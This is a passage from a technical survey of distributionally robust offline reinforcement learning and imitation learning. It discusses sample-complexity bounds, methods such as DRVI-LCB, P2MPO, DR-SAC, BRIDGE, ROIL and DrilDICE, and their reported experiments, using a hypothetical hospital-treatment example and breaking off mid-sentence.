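In 2021, Zhou and others published the first sample-size guarantee for this problem, using Kullback–Leibler sets. Their method replaces $P$ with the empirical kernel and solves the robust problem as if the centre were exact. The guarantee requires the dataset to include every state and action with some minimum frequency, and the required sample size grows exponentially with $1/(1-\gamma)$. The frequency requirement matters because a shift set gives little protection against a badly estimated centre. With a total variation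 shift of 0.2, the worst-case averages of drugs A and B both fall by 2, so a learner that overestimates B from a few lucky records will still choose it.

Shi and Chi therefore subtract a penalty for sampling error as well. Their algorithm, DRVI-LCB, repeats the update

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow\max\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{q:\,D(q\|\hat P_{s,a})\le\sigma}q^{\top}V-b(s,a),\;0\Big\},$$

with a penalty of order

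$$b(s,a)\approx\frac{1}{\sigma(1-\gamma)}\sqrt{\frac{1}{\hat p_{\min}(s,a)\,n(s,a)}},$$

capped at about the highest possible value. Here $\hat p_{\min}(s,a)$ is the smallest positive frequency among the recorded next states. It appears because a Kullback–Leibler adversary puts extra weight on bad outcomes, and the frequencies of rare outcomes are the hardest to estimate. The rarest outcome has a share of 20% in drug A's 500 records and 10% in drug B's 50. The penalty for B is therefore 4.5 times the penalty for A, whereas a penalty based only on the number of records would be 3.2 times as large.

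The factor $1/\sigma$ comes from the proof, which bounds the dual variable in the adversary's problem by the range of values divided by $\sigma$. It makes the penalty grow without bound as $\sigma$ goes to zero, which looks wrong because the problem then approaches ordinary offline reinforcement learning. The theorem also has a burn-in requirement, a minimum number of records that makes it likely that the data include every outcome that can occur. If the rarest state–action pair makes up 1% of the data and its rarest outcome has a probability of 0.2%, the burn-in is on the order of 50,000 records.

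#### Double pessimism

A separate penalty for each state and action is only practical when the learner can list them. Blanchet, Lu and colleagues, in *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replace the penalty with a second worst case. Their method, P2MPO, first builds a confidence region $\hat{\mathcal P}_n$ like CPPO's, which contains every kernel in a model class that stays close to the maximum-likelihood model on the recorded states and actions. Each kernel in the region is a plausible centre and has its own shift set. The method values a policy by its worst result over all of these sets,

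$$J(\pi)=\min_{P'\in\hat{\mathcal P}_n}\;\min_{Q\in\Phi(P')}R(\pi,Q),$$

and chooses the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest $J$.

If the confidence region contains the old kernel $P$, then $J(\pi)\le R_\Phi(\pi,P)$ for every policy. Let $\pi^{*}$ be the best robust policy. The earlier argument about width then gives

$$R_\Phi(\pi^{*},P)-R_\Phi(\hat\pi,P)\;\le\;\max_{P'\in\hat{\mathcal P}_n}\big[R_\Phi(\pi^{*},P)-R_\Phi(\pi^{*},P')\big].$$

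The right-hand side is a comparison between shift sets with the same radius but different centres. As the data accumulate, the plausible centres move closer together and the difference goes to zero, even though each shift set stays the same size. Blanchet and colleagues show that the loss shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of trajectories.

With finitely many states and rectangular total variation sets, the two minimisations can be combined into one over a set of radius $\rho_n+\sigma$, as in the table above. With a learned model they remain separate, and maximising $J$ exactly, as the theorem assumes, is at least as hard as the search that made CPPO impractical.

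### What the records have to cover

Ordinary offline learning needs data that include the states and actions a good policy reaches in the old environment. When the environment can shift, the data must also include those that the best robust policy would reach in every environment in the shift set. Shi and Chi measure this with a concentrability coefficient, which is the largest ratio of the policy's occupancy, clipped at $1/S$, to the data distribution over all kernels in $\Phi(P)$. Blanchet and colleagues average the squared ratio of the two distributions instead of taking the largest ratio, which gives a smaller number when only a few states have a high ratio.

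In the earlier two-state hospital example, suppose a patient starts severe and always takes drug A. A total variation shift of 0.2 can lower the chance of improvement from 0.6 to 0.4 and the chance of staying mild from 0.9 to 0.7. The patient then spends 51% of the discounted time severe instead of 26%, the value drops from 7.40 to 4.93, and the unclipped coefficient rises from 1.23 to 1.75.

The increase can be much larger when some states are rare. If 1% of patients became critical each week under the old kernel, a Kullback–Leibler shift of 0.1 could raise that to about 8%, so critical patients could be eight times as common as the records suggest. An adversary constrained by total variation instead of Kullback–Leibler divergence can also send patients to states that nobody reached in the old environment. The coefficient is then finite only if the dataset includes the robust policy's action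 in every state, so the hospital needs records of every kind of patient, though not of bad treatments.

Blanchet and colleagues reduce the data needed for large problems by assuming that the state consists of separate features, each of which depends on only a few others. For example, 20 yes-or-no symptoms give about a million states, and their general bound for total variation sets grows with the square of that number, which is about a trillion. If each symptom depends on two others, a factor of 3,200 replaces the trillion. However, the coverage coefficient in the new bound still compares complete combinations of symptoms, so it can remain very large.

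### When robustness needs more data and when it needs less

The sharpest results on sample size assume the learner can draw the same number of samples for every state and action, which removes the problem of data coverage. Under that assumption, the ordinary problem needs on the order of $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2)$ samples for an error of $\epsilon$. Chen and colleagues compare this number with the requirements for total variation and chi-square sets. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) gives the tightest bounds so far for Kullback–Leibler sets, which depend on $p$, the smallest positive transition probability in the old kernel.

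The table gives the sample size each set requires as a multiple of the ordinary sample size, leaving out constants and logarithms. The example uses $\gamma=0.99$, $\sigma=0.1$ and $p=0.05$, and the formulas are those that apply at these values.

| Shift set | Lower bound | Upper bound | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | $(1-\gamma)/\sigma$ | $(1-\gamma)/\sigma$ | 0.1 |
| Chi-square | $1+\sigma/(1-\gamma)$ | $1+\sqrt\sigma/(1-\gamma)$ | 11 to 33 |
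| Kullback–Leibler | $\sigma e^{\sigma}/(1-\gamma)$ | $1+2\sqrt\sigma/p+\sqrt\sigma/(1-\gamma)$ | 11 to 45 |

The same radius allows different amounts of change under different distances. A Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.1, for example, allows total variation distances of up to 0.22. But choosing radii that allow similar amounts of change would not eliminate the difference in data requirements, because learning with a total variation set never requires more data than the ordinary problem, while learning with a chi-square set never requires less.

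Total variation sets save data because they shorten the learner's horizon. In any state, the adversary can send the patient to the worst state with probability $\sigma$. Robust values in different states therefore differ by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\sigma)},$$

which is about 9 in the example, compared with 100 in the ordinary problem. A treatment decision then matters for roughly ten weeks instead of a hundred, and the learner needs less data to rank the treatments. This saving has a price if the environment stays the same, because the learner may pass over a treatment whose benefits take longer than ten weeks to appear.

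Kullback–Leibler and chi-square sets need more data because their shape depends on the centre. Suppose a fatal outcome has a true probability of 1%, but the estimate from the data is 0.5%. With $\sigma=0.1$, a total variation adversary raises these figures to 11% and 10.5%, so the error is still half a percentage point. A Kullback–Leibler adversary raises them to 8.1% and 6.2%, which makes the error almost four times as large. Chen and colleagues give the same explanation for chi-square sets.

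Wang and colleagues prove that a Kullback–Leibler set needs no more data than the ordinary problem, up to constants and logarithms, when its radius $\sigma$ is below both $p$ and $(1-\gamma)^2$. At $\gamma=0.99$, the radius must be below 0.0001, which allows a total variation shift of at most 0.007, so the guarantee covers almost no change in the environment.

At very large radii, the number of samples needed falls again. Once $\sigma$ reaches $\log(1/p)$, or about 3 in the example, the adversary can put all the probability on the worst possible outcome. The learner then needs to know only which outcomes are possible, so about $1/p=20$ samples per state and action are enough, up to logarithms. For an error of 1, the ordinary problem needs on the order of a million. However, the resulting policy treats a one-in-twenty disaster as a certainty, so few hospitals would want to use it.

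These bounds do not carry over directly to a fixed dataset. For offline data, Shi and Chi's algorithm needs on the order of

$$\frac{S\,C}{p\,(1-\gamma)^4\sigma^2\epsilon^2}$$

records once the burn-in is over, where $C$ is their robust coefficient and $p$ counts only transitions under the best robust policy. Leaving aside any difference in $C$, that is 200,000 times the ordinary offline requirement in the example. Much of this factor probably reflects the older analysis, since the corresponding factor with samples on demand is at most 45. Shi and Chi prove that a factor of $1/(p\sigma^2)$ is unavoidable when $\sigma$ is close to, but still below, $\log(1/p)$. For radii such as 0.1, their lower bounds leave the offline cost open.

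### One decision per patient

In a *contextual bandit*, the learner sees a patient's characteristics, chooses one treatment and observes one outcome, and the choice has no effect on later patients. A bandit has no transition kernel, so the shift set is placed around the joint distribution of characteristics and outcomes. The adversary can then make hard-to-treat patients more common and treatments less effective.

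Write $x_i$, $a_i$ and $r_i$ for the characteristics, treatment and outcome score in record $i$, and $\pi_b(a\mid x)$ for the probability that the doctors chose treatment $a$. For a deterministic policy $\pi$ and a Kullback–Leibler set, the dual from earlier gives the estimate

$$\max_{\alpha>0}\Big\{-\alpha\log\Big[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\mathbf 1\{a_i=\pi(x_i)\}}{\pi_b(a_i\mid x_i)}\,e^{-r_i/\alpha}\Big]-\alpha\sigma\Big\}.$$

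The fraction uses only the records in which the doctors did what the policy would do, and gives more weight to treatments they rarely chose. The doctors must have used the policy's treatment at least sometimes for every kind of patient. For a fixed $\alpha$, the learner can choose each patient's treatment separately, but the best $\alpha$ depends on the whole population. The estimate accounts only for deployment shift, so it needs a separate allowance for sampling error when it relies on a few heavily weighted records.

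Suppose drug C gives every patient a score of 6, while drug D gives 70% of patients a 10 and the rest a 0, for an average of 7. Without a shift set, the learner prescribes D. A Kullback–Leibler adversary cannot lower C's average, because all of C's outcomes are the same, but it lowers D's average to 6 at a radius of 0.023. Beyond that radius, the learner switches to C. A Wasserstein adversary that moves only the scores lowers both averages by exactly the radius until C's average reaches zero, so D's average remains higher.

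Wasserstein sets become more useful under covariate shift, where the adversary changes patients' characteristics but not how the response to treatment depends on them. The worst-case value then depends on how quickly a treatment's benefit changes with those characteristics. Suppose one treatment has an average score of 8 that drops by 0.1 for each point blood pressure rises, and another has an average of 7.5 that drops by 0.02. A 10-point rise lowers the averages to 7 and 7.3, so the robust learner chooses the second treatment. A policy that switches treatments at a threshold can be fragile under such a set, because the adversary can move many patients across the threshold with small changes to their characteristics. The set may also include patients unlike any in the records, whose responses the learner has to extrapolate from a model.

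### Tests in changed environments

Shi and Chi tested their algorithm on a gambler who bets on coin flips and tries to reach a balance of 50 within 100 bets. The coin in the data came up heads with probability 0.6. They trained robust policies with radii of 0.01 and 0.2, using 1,000 samples for each state, action and step, and measured how often the gambler won when the probability of heads was anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. The smaller set includes probabilities of heads down to about 0.53 and the larger one includes them down to about 0.29, so the tests below about 0.29 lie outside both sets.

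The ordinary optimal policy, computed from the exact kernel, won most often when the coin was close to the original. When the probability of heads fell below about 0.5, this policy did much worse than the robust policies. A cautious policy in this game probably bets more boldly, because small bets suit a favourable coin but prolong the game, and every extra flip of an unfavourable coin works against the gambler. In a separate test with a radius of 0.1 and only 100 samples for each state, action and step, the penalty for sampling error reduced the loss at every starting balance.

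*DR-SAC* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is a robust version of soft actor-critic for continuous states and actions. Soft actor-critic is a popular method that trains one network to estimate values and another to choose actions, with a bonus for random behaviour. DR-SAC uses a Kullback–Leibler shift set, in which the adversary can only reweight recorded outcomes. In offline data with continuous states, each state–action pair usually has a single recorded next state, so the adversary has nothing to reweight and the robust update becomes the ordinary one. DR-SAC therefore trains a generative model on the dataset and samples several possible next states for each pair. It also trains one function to give the adversary's dual variable for every pair, instead of searching for each one separately. Training took over 80% less time than with RFQI, an earlier robust method based on total variation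 sets.

On five control tasks with perturbed environments, DR-SAC's average reward was up to 9.8 times that of ordinary soft actor-critic. Such a ratio can be large because the ordinary policy gets almost no reward after the change, and it doesn't measure how much reward the robust policy loses when nothing has changed. The robust update doesn't take a worst case over plausible centres, so errors in the generative model move the whole shift set. Cui and colleagues prove that the exact version converges to the best robust policy when there are finitely many actions, but the networks used in the tests only approximate that version.

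Huang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty*, analyse a similar method for all four distances, with theorems but no experiments. They fit a diffusion model to the offline transitions once and keep it as the centre. Their error bounds separate errors in this centre from the shift radius, which they treat as a choice about the problem rather than a confidence statement. Every round collects new data from the old environment under the current policy, so the method is not purely offline. It uses these data to find which states the policy visits, but not to improve the centre, so further rounds cannot correct a poor transition model.

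Huang and colleagues require the original dataset to cover the states and actions that the policies visit in the old environment, but not those they visit in the environments in the shift set. They can do this because they also assume that any action in any state can lead to any next state, with at least some minimum probability density. In a hospital, this would mean that a patient in any condition could be in any other condition a week later.

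## Sets built around expert demonstrations

Demonstrations show what an expert did in each state but contain no rewards, so the learner cannot look for the kernel that gives its policy the lowest value. Instead of kernels, the ambiguity set can contain every policy that could plausibly have produced the demonstrations. This guards against sampling error, because a finite number of demonstrations could have come from more than one expert policy. Alternatively, the set can contain distributions of states on which the copied policy might be evaluated, which guards against demonstrations that include too few of the states that matter.

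### Which experts fit the demonstrations

Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, build a set of plausible experts around a policy obtained by behavioural cloning. Their method, BRIDGE, then searches this set for the best policy by asking people which of two trajectories they prefer. It measures how far apart two policies are by the *Hellinger distance* $h$ between the trajectories they produce:

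$$h(P,Q)^2=1-\sum_{\tau}\sqrt{P(\tau)\,Q(\tau)} .$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory, a complete sequence of states and actions. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they have no trajectory in common.

The cloned policy $\hat\pi$ is the candidate that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. If the list of candidates $\Pi$ is finite and includes the expert $\pi_E$, a short argument limits how far $\hat\pi$ can be from $\pi_E$. Take any fixed candidate $\pi$ and one expert trajectory, and divide the probability of the trajectory under $\pi$ by its probability under $\pi_E$. The transition probabilities cancel, so the ratio depends only on the actions. The square root of this ratio averages $1-h^2$, where $h$ is the distance between $\pi$ and $\pi_E$. Over $n$ independent trajectories, the product of the square roots therefore averages at most $e^{-nh^2}$.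 By Markov's inequality and a union bound, with probability at least $1-\delta$ the product is at most $(|\Pi|/\delta)\,e^{-nh^2}$ for every candidate at once. For the cloned policy the product is at least 1, because no candidate fits the data better. Hence

$$h(\hat\pi,\pi_E)\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} .$$

Twenty kinds of patient and two drugs give about a million deterministic policies. Given 1,000 complete courses of treatment and $\delta=0.05$, the cloned policy is within 0.13 of the doctors' policy. The two distributions over whole courses of treatment then differ by at most 0.18 in total variation.

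This distance depends on the true transition kernel, which the learner does not know. BRIDGE estimates the kernel from the same demonstrations and measures every distance under the estimate, so the radius has to allow for errors in the kernel as well. Suppose $R_1$ bounds the squared distance between the cloned policy and the expert under the true kernel, and $R_2$ bounds the squared distance between the expert's trajectories under the true and estimated kernels. For trajectories of $H$ steps, the radius is

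$$\rho=\sqrt{R_1}+\sqrt{R_2}\,\Big(1+\sqrt{H\big(1+2\sqrt{R_1}/p_{\min}\big)}\Big).$$

The last term is there because the demonstrations determine the kernel only at states and actions the expert visits, and the cloned policy may visit some of them more often than the expert does. It visits them at most $1+2\sqrt{R_1}/p_{\min}$ times as often, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive probability with which the expert visits any state and action at any step. The learner has to know or assume $p_{\min}$. The bound on the ratio does not cover states and actions that the expert never visits, so the argument holds only if the cloned policy avoids them. It does avoid them once the demonstrations include every state the expert can reach at each step.

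With finitely many states, Macuglia and colleagues use $R_1=4S\log(2A/\delta)/n$ and $R_2=4S^2A\log(2nH/\delta)/n$. The radius is then of order $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors, and the set contains the expert with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The constants are too large for practical use. One of the test problems is a grid with 16 squares, five actions and ten steps. With 1,000 demonstrations and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives a radius above 30, but no Hellinger distance exceeds 1, so the set would contain every policy. The radius would drop below 1 only after more than a million demonstrations. The experiments must therefore have used a much smaller radius, without the theorem's guarantee. The table shows the percentage of candidate policies that remained in the set on this grid, averaged over 100 runs. "Noise" is the probability that a random action replaced the expert's.

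| Demonstrations | No noise | 10% noise | 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 40 | 58.5% | 80.4% | 95.3% |
| 80 | 28.9% | 66.3% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 8.0% | 65.6% | 95.4% |

The set shrinks quickly with clean data, but with 20% noise it hardly shrinks, even with 1,000 demonstrations. The table reports only the size of the set, not how often the set still contained the expert.

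#### How the set speeds up later learning

In each round of the second stage, BRIDGE picks two policies from the set, and a person says which of two resulting trajectories is better. A known function summarises each trajectory as a feature vector of length at most $B$. The probability of preferring one trajectory depends on a weighted sum of the differences in features, and the learner has to find the weights. It compares the pair of policies it is most uncertain about, and drops any policy that is very probably worse than another.

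Without demonstrations, the average features of two policies can be up to $2B$ apart. Two policies in a Hellinger ball of radius $\rho$ are at most $2\rho$ apart, so their average features differ by at most $4\sqrt2\,B\rho$. A smaller set therefore leaves less to learn and makes each wrong choice less costly. Macuglia and colleagues write this bound as $4\sqrt2\,B/\sqrt n$, which replaces the radius with $1/\sqrt n$ and omits its constants. After $T$ rounds, the total regret is at most of order

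$$\sqrt{T\log(1+T/n)}+\sqrt{\frac{T}{n\,p_{\min}}} ,$$

up to constants and logarithms. For 200 rounds, going from 20 to 2,000 demonstrations reduces the first term by a factor of five and the second by a factor of ten.

The theorem assumes that the expert's policy is already the best one by the standard behind people's stated preferences, so the comparisons only need to correct errors in the cloning. If a hospital wants the comparisons to correct the doctors' own mistakes, more demonstrations can make things worse, because the set shrinks around what the doctors already do and may exclude the better policy.

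BRIDGE had lower total regret than either cloning or learning from preferences alone on two small decision problems and two simulated robots. The robot version follows the theory less closely. Its candidates are copies of the cloned policy with random changes to the network's parameters, and it keeps those whose average features lie within a chosen Euclidean distance of the cloned policy's. When Macuglia and colleagues varied this distance on a robot arm, a large distance made BRIDGE perform much like learning from preferences alone. A very small distance excluded the good policies, and no number of comparisons could make up for their absence.

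### Asking when plausible experts disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) uses a set of plausible demonstrators to decide when the learner should ask the real one to act. The learner starts with a prior distribution over a list of candidate demonstrators and updates it each time it sees the real one act. At every step it ranks the candidates by posterior probability. It keeps each one whose probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of that candidate and all those ranked above it. The learner then takes each action with a probability equal to the lowest that any remaining candidate gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and with the leftover probability $\theta$ the learner asks the demonstrator to act.

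Suppose two candidate doctors remain. One prescribes drug A to 90% of severe patients, the other prescribes it to 60%, and both give the rest drug B. The minimum probabilities are 0.6 for A and 0.1 for B, which sum to 0.7, so the learner asks the remaining 30% of the time. With two candidates, the probability of asking equals the total variation distance between them.

If the true demonstrator is in the set, the learner is never more likely to choose an action by itself than the demonstrator would be. When the decisions it hands back to the demonstrator are included, each action has at most $1+\theta$ times the demonstrator's probability. Events can therefore diverge from what the demonstrator would have caused only while the learner is still handing decisions back. This holds even if the environment never restarts, whereas most imitation learning theory assumes many separate episodes.

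Cohen and colleagues prove that the true demonstrator stays in the set at every step with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, where $w$ is its prior probability. With $A$ possible actions, they also prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\Big]\;\le\;\frac{A}{\alpha^{3}}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big).$$

The learner may keep asking questions forever, but the expected number in the first $t$ steps grows no faster than $t^{2/3}$. Any event that is extremely unlikely under the demonstrator is also unlikely under the learner, provided the environment responds only to the action and not to who chose it. However, the bound on the event's probability under the learner is weak, because it falls only about as fast as the inverse cube of a logarithm.

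In a small simulation, a travel agent chose four yes-or-no restaurant features for each of three demanding clients. There were about 531,000 candidate agents, and $\alpha$ was $10^{-14}$. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the learner asked about 487 questions per run, and no client left. Only three-eighths of the steps required a recommendation, so the agent had to make about 4% of those decisions. If all candidates start out equally likely, the theorem's bound for this problem exceeds $10^{50}$, which is too large to indicate how many questions to expect.

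The guarantees require the true demonstrator to be on the list, which Cohen and colleagues consider unrealistic in many applications. They also require $\alpha$ to be well below a prior probability that the designer can only estimate. Most importantly for this report, an offline learner cannot query the demonstrator.

In *ROIL*, Doko, Yang and colleagues (2024) handle disagreement among candidate policies without querying the expert. They keep every policy that takes the demonstrated action in each demonstrated state, treat each as a possible expert, and choose the one with the smallest worst-case regret against these possible experts. Because the demonstrations include no rewards, the worst case also covers every reward function that is a weighted sum of known features. For a deterministic expert and a given transition kernel, the problem reduces to a linear program.

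This set depends on which states appear in the demonstrations but not on how often they appear. If every state appears, only the expert's policy remains, and ROIL recovers it. Methods that match the observed frequency of states can fail on the same data. Doko and colleagues give an example in which the data contain one demonstration of each of two states, but the expert spends very different amounts of time in them. A method that matches the equal frequencies picks a different policy from the expert's, even though the data show the correct action in every state.

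Ignoring frequencies also discards information. In another example, one action leads from the starting state to a good state and the other to a bad one. The demonstrations never include the starting state but include many visits to the good state. A person would infer that the expert took the first action, but ROIL treats both actions as equally plausible and chooses each half the time. To address this, Doko and colleagues exclude experts whose average features are far from those in the data, which helps only if the recorded frequencies are roughly right.

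### Which states the policy will face

Behavioural cloning minimises the average loss over recorded states. Write $C_\pi(s)$ for the loss of policy $\pi$ in state $s$, such as the probability of choosing a different action from the expert's, and $d_D$ for the distribution of recorded states. If the records are uneven, a low average under $d_D$ may hide a high average under the expert's own occupancy distribution $d_E$. A robust learner instead solves

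$$\min_\pi\;\max_{d\in\mathcal Q}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}\big[C_\pi(s)\big],$$

where $\mathcal Q$ is a set of state distributions. If $\mathcal Q$ contains $d_E$, the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the loss under $d_E$. The choice of $\mathcal Q$ matters only if the policy cannot match the expert in every state, because a policy with no loss anywhere is optimal for any set.

In the earlier two-state hospital, a patient who starts severe is severe for 26% of the discounted time on drug A, and for 30% if severe patients get drug B. Suppose the doctors always prescribe A, but only 10% of the records show severe patients, because staff were too busy to file the difficult cases. A crude imitation policy makes the wrong choice for 20% of severe patients and 5% of mild ones.

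| States the adversary may use | Largest share of severe patients | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded frequencies only | 10% | 0.065 |
| Any distribution | 100% | 0.200 |
| Total variation radius 0.3 | 40% | 0.110 |
| Any policy's occupancy | 30% | 0.095 |
| The doctors' occupancy | 26% | 0.089 |

An unrestricted adversary puts all the weight on the state with the highest loss, so the learner works only on its worst state, however rare that state is.

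*DR-BC*, short for distributionally robust behavioural cloning, limits the adversary to distributions within a total variation distance $\rho$ of $d_D$. By the same rule as for values earlier, the worst-case loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_D}\big[C_\pi(s)\big]+\rho\,\Big(\max_s C_\pi(s)-\min_s C_\pi(s)\Big),$$

as long as the states with the lowest loss have a total weight of at least $\rho$. In the example, a radius of 0.1 would give a worst-case loss of 0.08, below the true 0.089, because the set would not contain the doctors' occupancy. A radius of 0.3 contains it, but also allows severe patients to take up 40% of the time, which no treatment policy in this hospital would produce. Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Behavioral Cloning for Robust Imitation Learning*, introduced DR-BC to deal with changes in the transition kernel, and Agrawal, Jain and colleagues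 (2025), in *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning*, make a similar objection in that setting.

*DrilDICE* removes the impossible distributions. Seo, Lee and colleagues presented it at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (2024). Their adversary may use only distributions that satisfy the *Bellman flow constraint*:

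$$\sum_a d(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{\bar s,\bar a}P(s\mid\bar s,\bar a)\,d(\bar s,\bar a)\qquad\text{for every }s,$$

where $p_0$ is the distribution of starting states. The time a policy spends in a state must equal the time that comes from starting there plus the time that comes from arriving there. Every policy's occupancy distribution satisfies this constraint, and every distribution that satisfies it is the occupancy of some policy.

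#### Deriving the weights

In place of a fixed radius, DrilDICE uses a penalty for moving away from the data. For a given $\pi$, the adversary maximises

$$\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,C_\pi(s)-\lambda\sum_{s,a}d_D(s,a)\,f\!\left(\frac{d(s,a)}{d_D(s,a)}\right)$$

subject to the flow constraint. The convex function $f$ determines the divergence. For example, $f(x)=x\log x$ gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

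The Lagrangian adds a multiplier $\nu(s)$ for the constraint at each state. Collecting everything that multiplies $d(s,a)$ gives

$$e(s,a)=C_\pi(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\nu(s')-\nu(s).$$

Now write $d(s,a)=w(s,a)\,d_D(s,a)$, so that $w$ is the *importance weight* of a record. The problem becomes

$$\min_\nu\;\max_{w\ge0}\;(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[\nu(s)]+\mathbb{E}_{d_D}\big[w(s,a)\,e(s,a)-\lambda f(w(s,a))\big].$$

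The minimum and maximum can appear in this order because the adversary's problem is concave in $d$ and has linear constraints. For a fixed $\nu$, the adversary can now choose each weight separately. Setting the derivative of $we-\lambda f(w)$ to zero gives $f'(w)=e/\lambda$, and since weights cannot be negative,

$$w^*(s,a)=\max\Big\{0,\,(f')^{-1}\Big(\frac{e(s,a)}{\lambda}\Big)\Big\}.$$

The learner alternates between adjusting the multiplier $\nu$, which enforces the flow constraint, and training the policy on the loss weighted by $w^*$. Because $\nu$ acts as a value function for imitation errors, a record can get a high weight for errors in its own state or for errors likely to follow it.

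Total variation corresponds to $f(x)=\tfrac12|x-1|$, whose derivative jumps and so has no inverse. Seo and colleagues smooth it to $\tfrac12\log\cosh(x-1)$, which gives

$$w^*=\max\big\{0,\;1+\tanh^{-1}(2e/\lambda)\big\}.$$

This "soft" total variation separates records sharply. It gives a record with $e/\lambda=0.45$ a weight of 2.5, compared with 1.45 under the chi-square choice $f(x)=\tfrac12(x-1)^2$. It gives zero weight to any record with $e/\lambda$ below about $-0.38$.

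The derivation implies that the adversary is less important than it seems. The weights can only rescale recorded state–action pairs, and all recorded actions are the expert's. If the expert is deterministic, every distribution of the form $w\,d_D$ therefore describes the expert's actions, and the only one that satisfies the flow constraint is the expert's own occupancy. In the hospital example, the weights have to be 2.6 for severe patients and 0.82 for mild ones, whatever the losses and $\lambda$ are. So if the records include every state the expert visits and the learner solves the problem exactly, the adversary has only one distribution available, and DrilDICE corrects the uneven records instead of guarding against a worst case.

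In practice the adversary has some freedom, because the learner enforces the constraint only approximately. The learner has a limited number of transitions and represents $\nu$ or the weights with a restricted class of functions. In the robot experiments, Seo and colleagues also replace the starting states with all recorded states, since the data contain few starting states. The penalty weight $\lambda$ then matters, and they choose it by tuning. No concentration bound connects $\lambda$ to the number of demonstrations, so the worst-case loss has no stated probability of being a valid upper bound.

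### Tests with uneven records

Seo and colleagues first tested DrilDICE in Four Rooms, a grid in which an agent walks from a start to a goal through connected rooms. They resampled an expert's records so that one room, or one direction of movement, made up 40% of the data. Room 3, for instance, rose from 8.9% to 40%. They ran each of the eight resulting settings 50 times, and kept the policies too simple to copy the expert everywhere. The learner computed the weights once, from the errors of an ordinary cloned policy, and then used them to train a new policy.

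The other tests used expert data for three simulated robots from the D4RL collection. In 18 settings, Seo and colleagues changed the proportion of records close to a typical state or action. In another 12, they sampled records unevenly over time, for example mostly from the beginning or end of each demonstration. They ran each setting five times. The table gives average scores, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

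| Method | Four Rooms | Four Rooms, worst quarter of episodes | Robots, changed proportions | Robots, uneven over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 89.7 | 59.9 | 28.9 | 27.5 |
| Unrestricted adversary | 89.8 | 60.0 | 24.7 | 23.8 |
| DR-BC | 89.9 | 60.5 | 29.7 | 25.5 |
| DemoDICE | 90.5 | 62.7 | 25.3 | 26.6 |
| OptiDICE-BC | 93.6 | 74.5 | 7.9 | 12.5 |
| DrilDICE | 94.3 | 77.3 | 57.0 | 45.8 |

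DemoDICE searches for the occupancy distribution closest to the data. OptiDICE-BC uses the same penalty and flow constraint as DrilDICE but selects the distribution with the lowest loss instead of the highest, so comparing the two shows whether using the worst case makes a difference.

DrilDICE had the highest average score in all eight Four Rooms settings, but OptiDICE-BC achieved 85% of its improvement over plain cloning. The derivation suggests that the difference should be small, since the best and worst cases coincide when the flow constraint leaves only one distribution. The approximations still matter, because DemoDICE would also reach that distribution if computed exactly, yet it improved much less. The largest gains came where cloning was weakest. When Room 3 dominated the data, the average score over the worst quarter of episodes rose from 55 to 80.

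This test may have given DR-BC little chance to do well. Its ten candidate radii ranged from 0.1 to 100, but a total variation distance cannot exceed 1, so seven of them placed no limit on the adversary. In four of the eight settings, DR-BC's scores were identical to those of plain behavior cloning.

On the robot tasks, choosing the worst case instead of the best made a large difference. DrilDICE had the highest average in 17 of the 18 settings with changed proportions and in 11 of the 12 with uneven sampling over time. The results probably differ from those in Four Rooms because a neural network enforces the flow constraint loosely when few recorded states repeat, which leaves the adversary much more freedom.

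Plain cloning did about as well as DrilDICE in some of these tests. On the one-legged hopper, with records mostly from the middle of each run, cloning scored 27.7, DrilDICE 25.6 and DemoDICE 38.7. DrilDICE's gains over cloning were smaller on the running robot, HalfCheetah, than on the other robots. When only 10% of HalfCheetah's records were close to the typical state, cloning scored 49.3 and DrilDICE 52.5, a difference well within the margin of error. With records mostly from early in each run, the scores were 72.7 and 77.1. With records mostly from the middle or end, both methods scored below 6, so reweighting could not make up for what the data lacked.

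The choice of divergence also has a large effect. When Seo and colleagues replaced soft total variation with a smoothed chi-square divergence, DrilDICE's average over the 18 settings fell from 57.0 to 40.5. On HalfCheetah it fell to 30.6, below plain cloning's 36.1. The nested-set argument for excluding impossible distributions does not determine which divergence to use, so a user would have to choose one by testing policies in the environment, which an offline learner cannot do.

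A lower imitation loss also does not always mean better performance. In tests with short segments of expert trajectories, Seo and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the error in predicting the expert's actions and the reward the robot earned. A small error at a critical moment can do more harm than a larger one elsewhere, for example by making the robot fall. Without rewards, the adversary can search for states where the policy differs most from the expert, but not for those where a difference would do the most harm.

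## Demonstrations used under changed dynamics

Suppose the hospital copies its doctors' prescribing from old records, and the illness then becomes harder to treat. Doctors who went on prescribing as before would see severe patients more often, so any mistakes the copied policy makes with severe patients would matter more. Write $\pi_D$ for the expert's policy and $d_T^{\pi_D}$ for the distribution of states it would visit under a transition kernel $T$. A robust imitator solves

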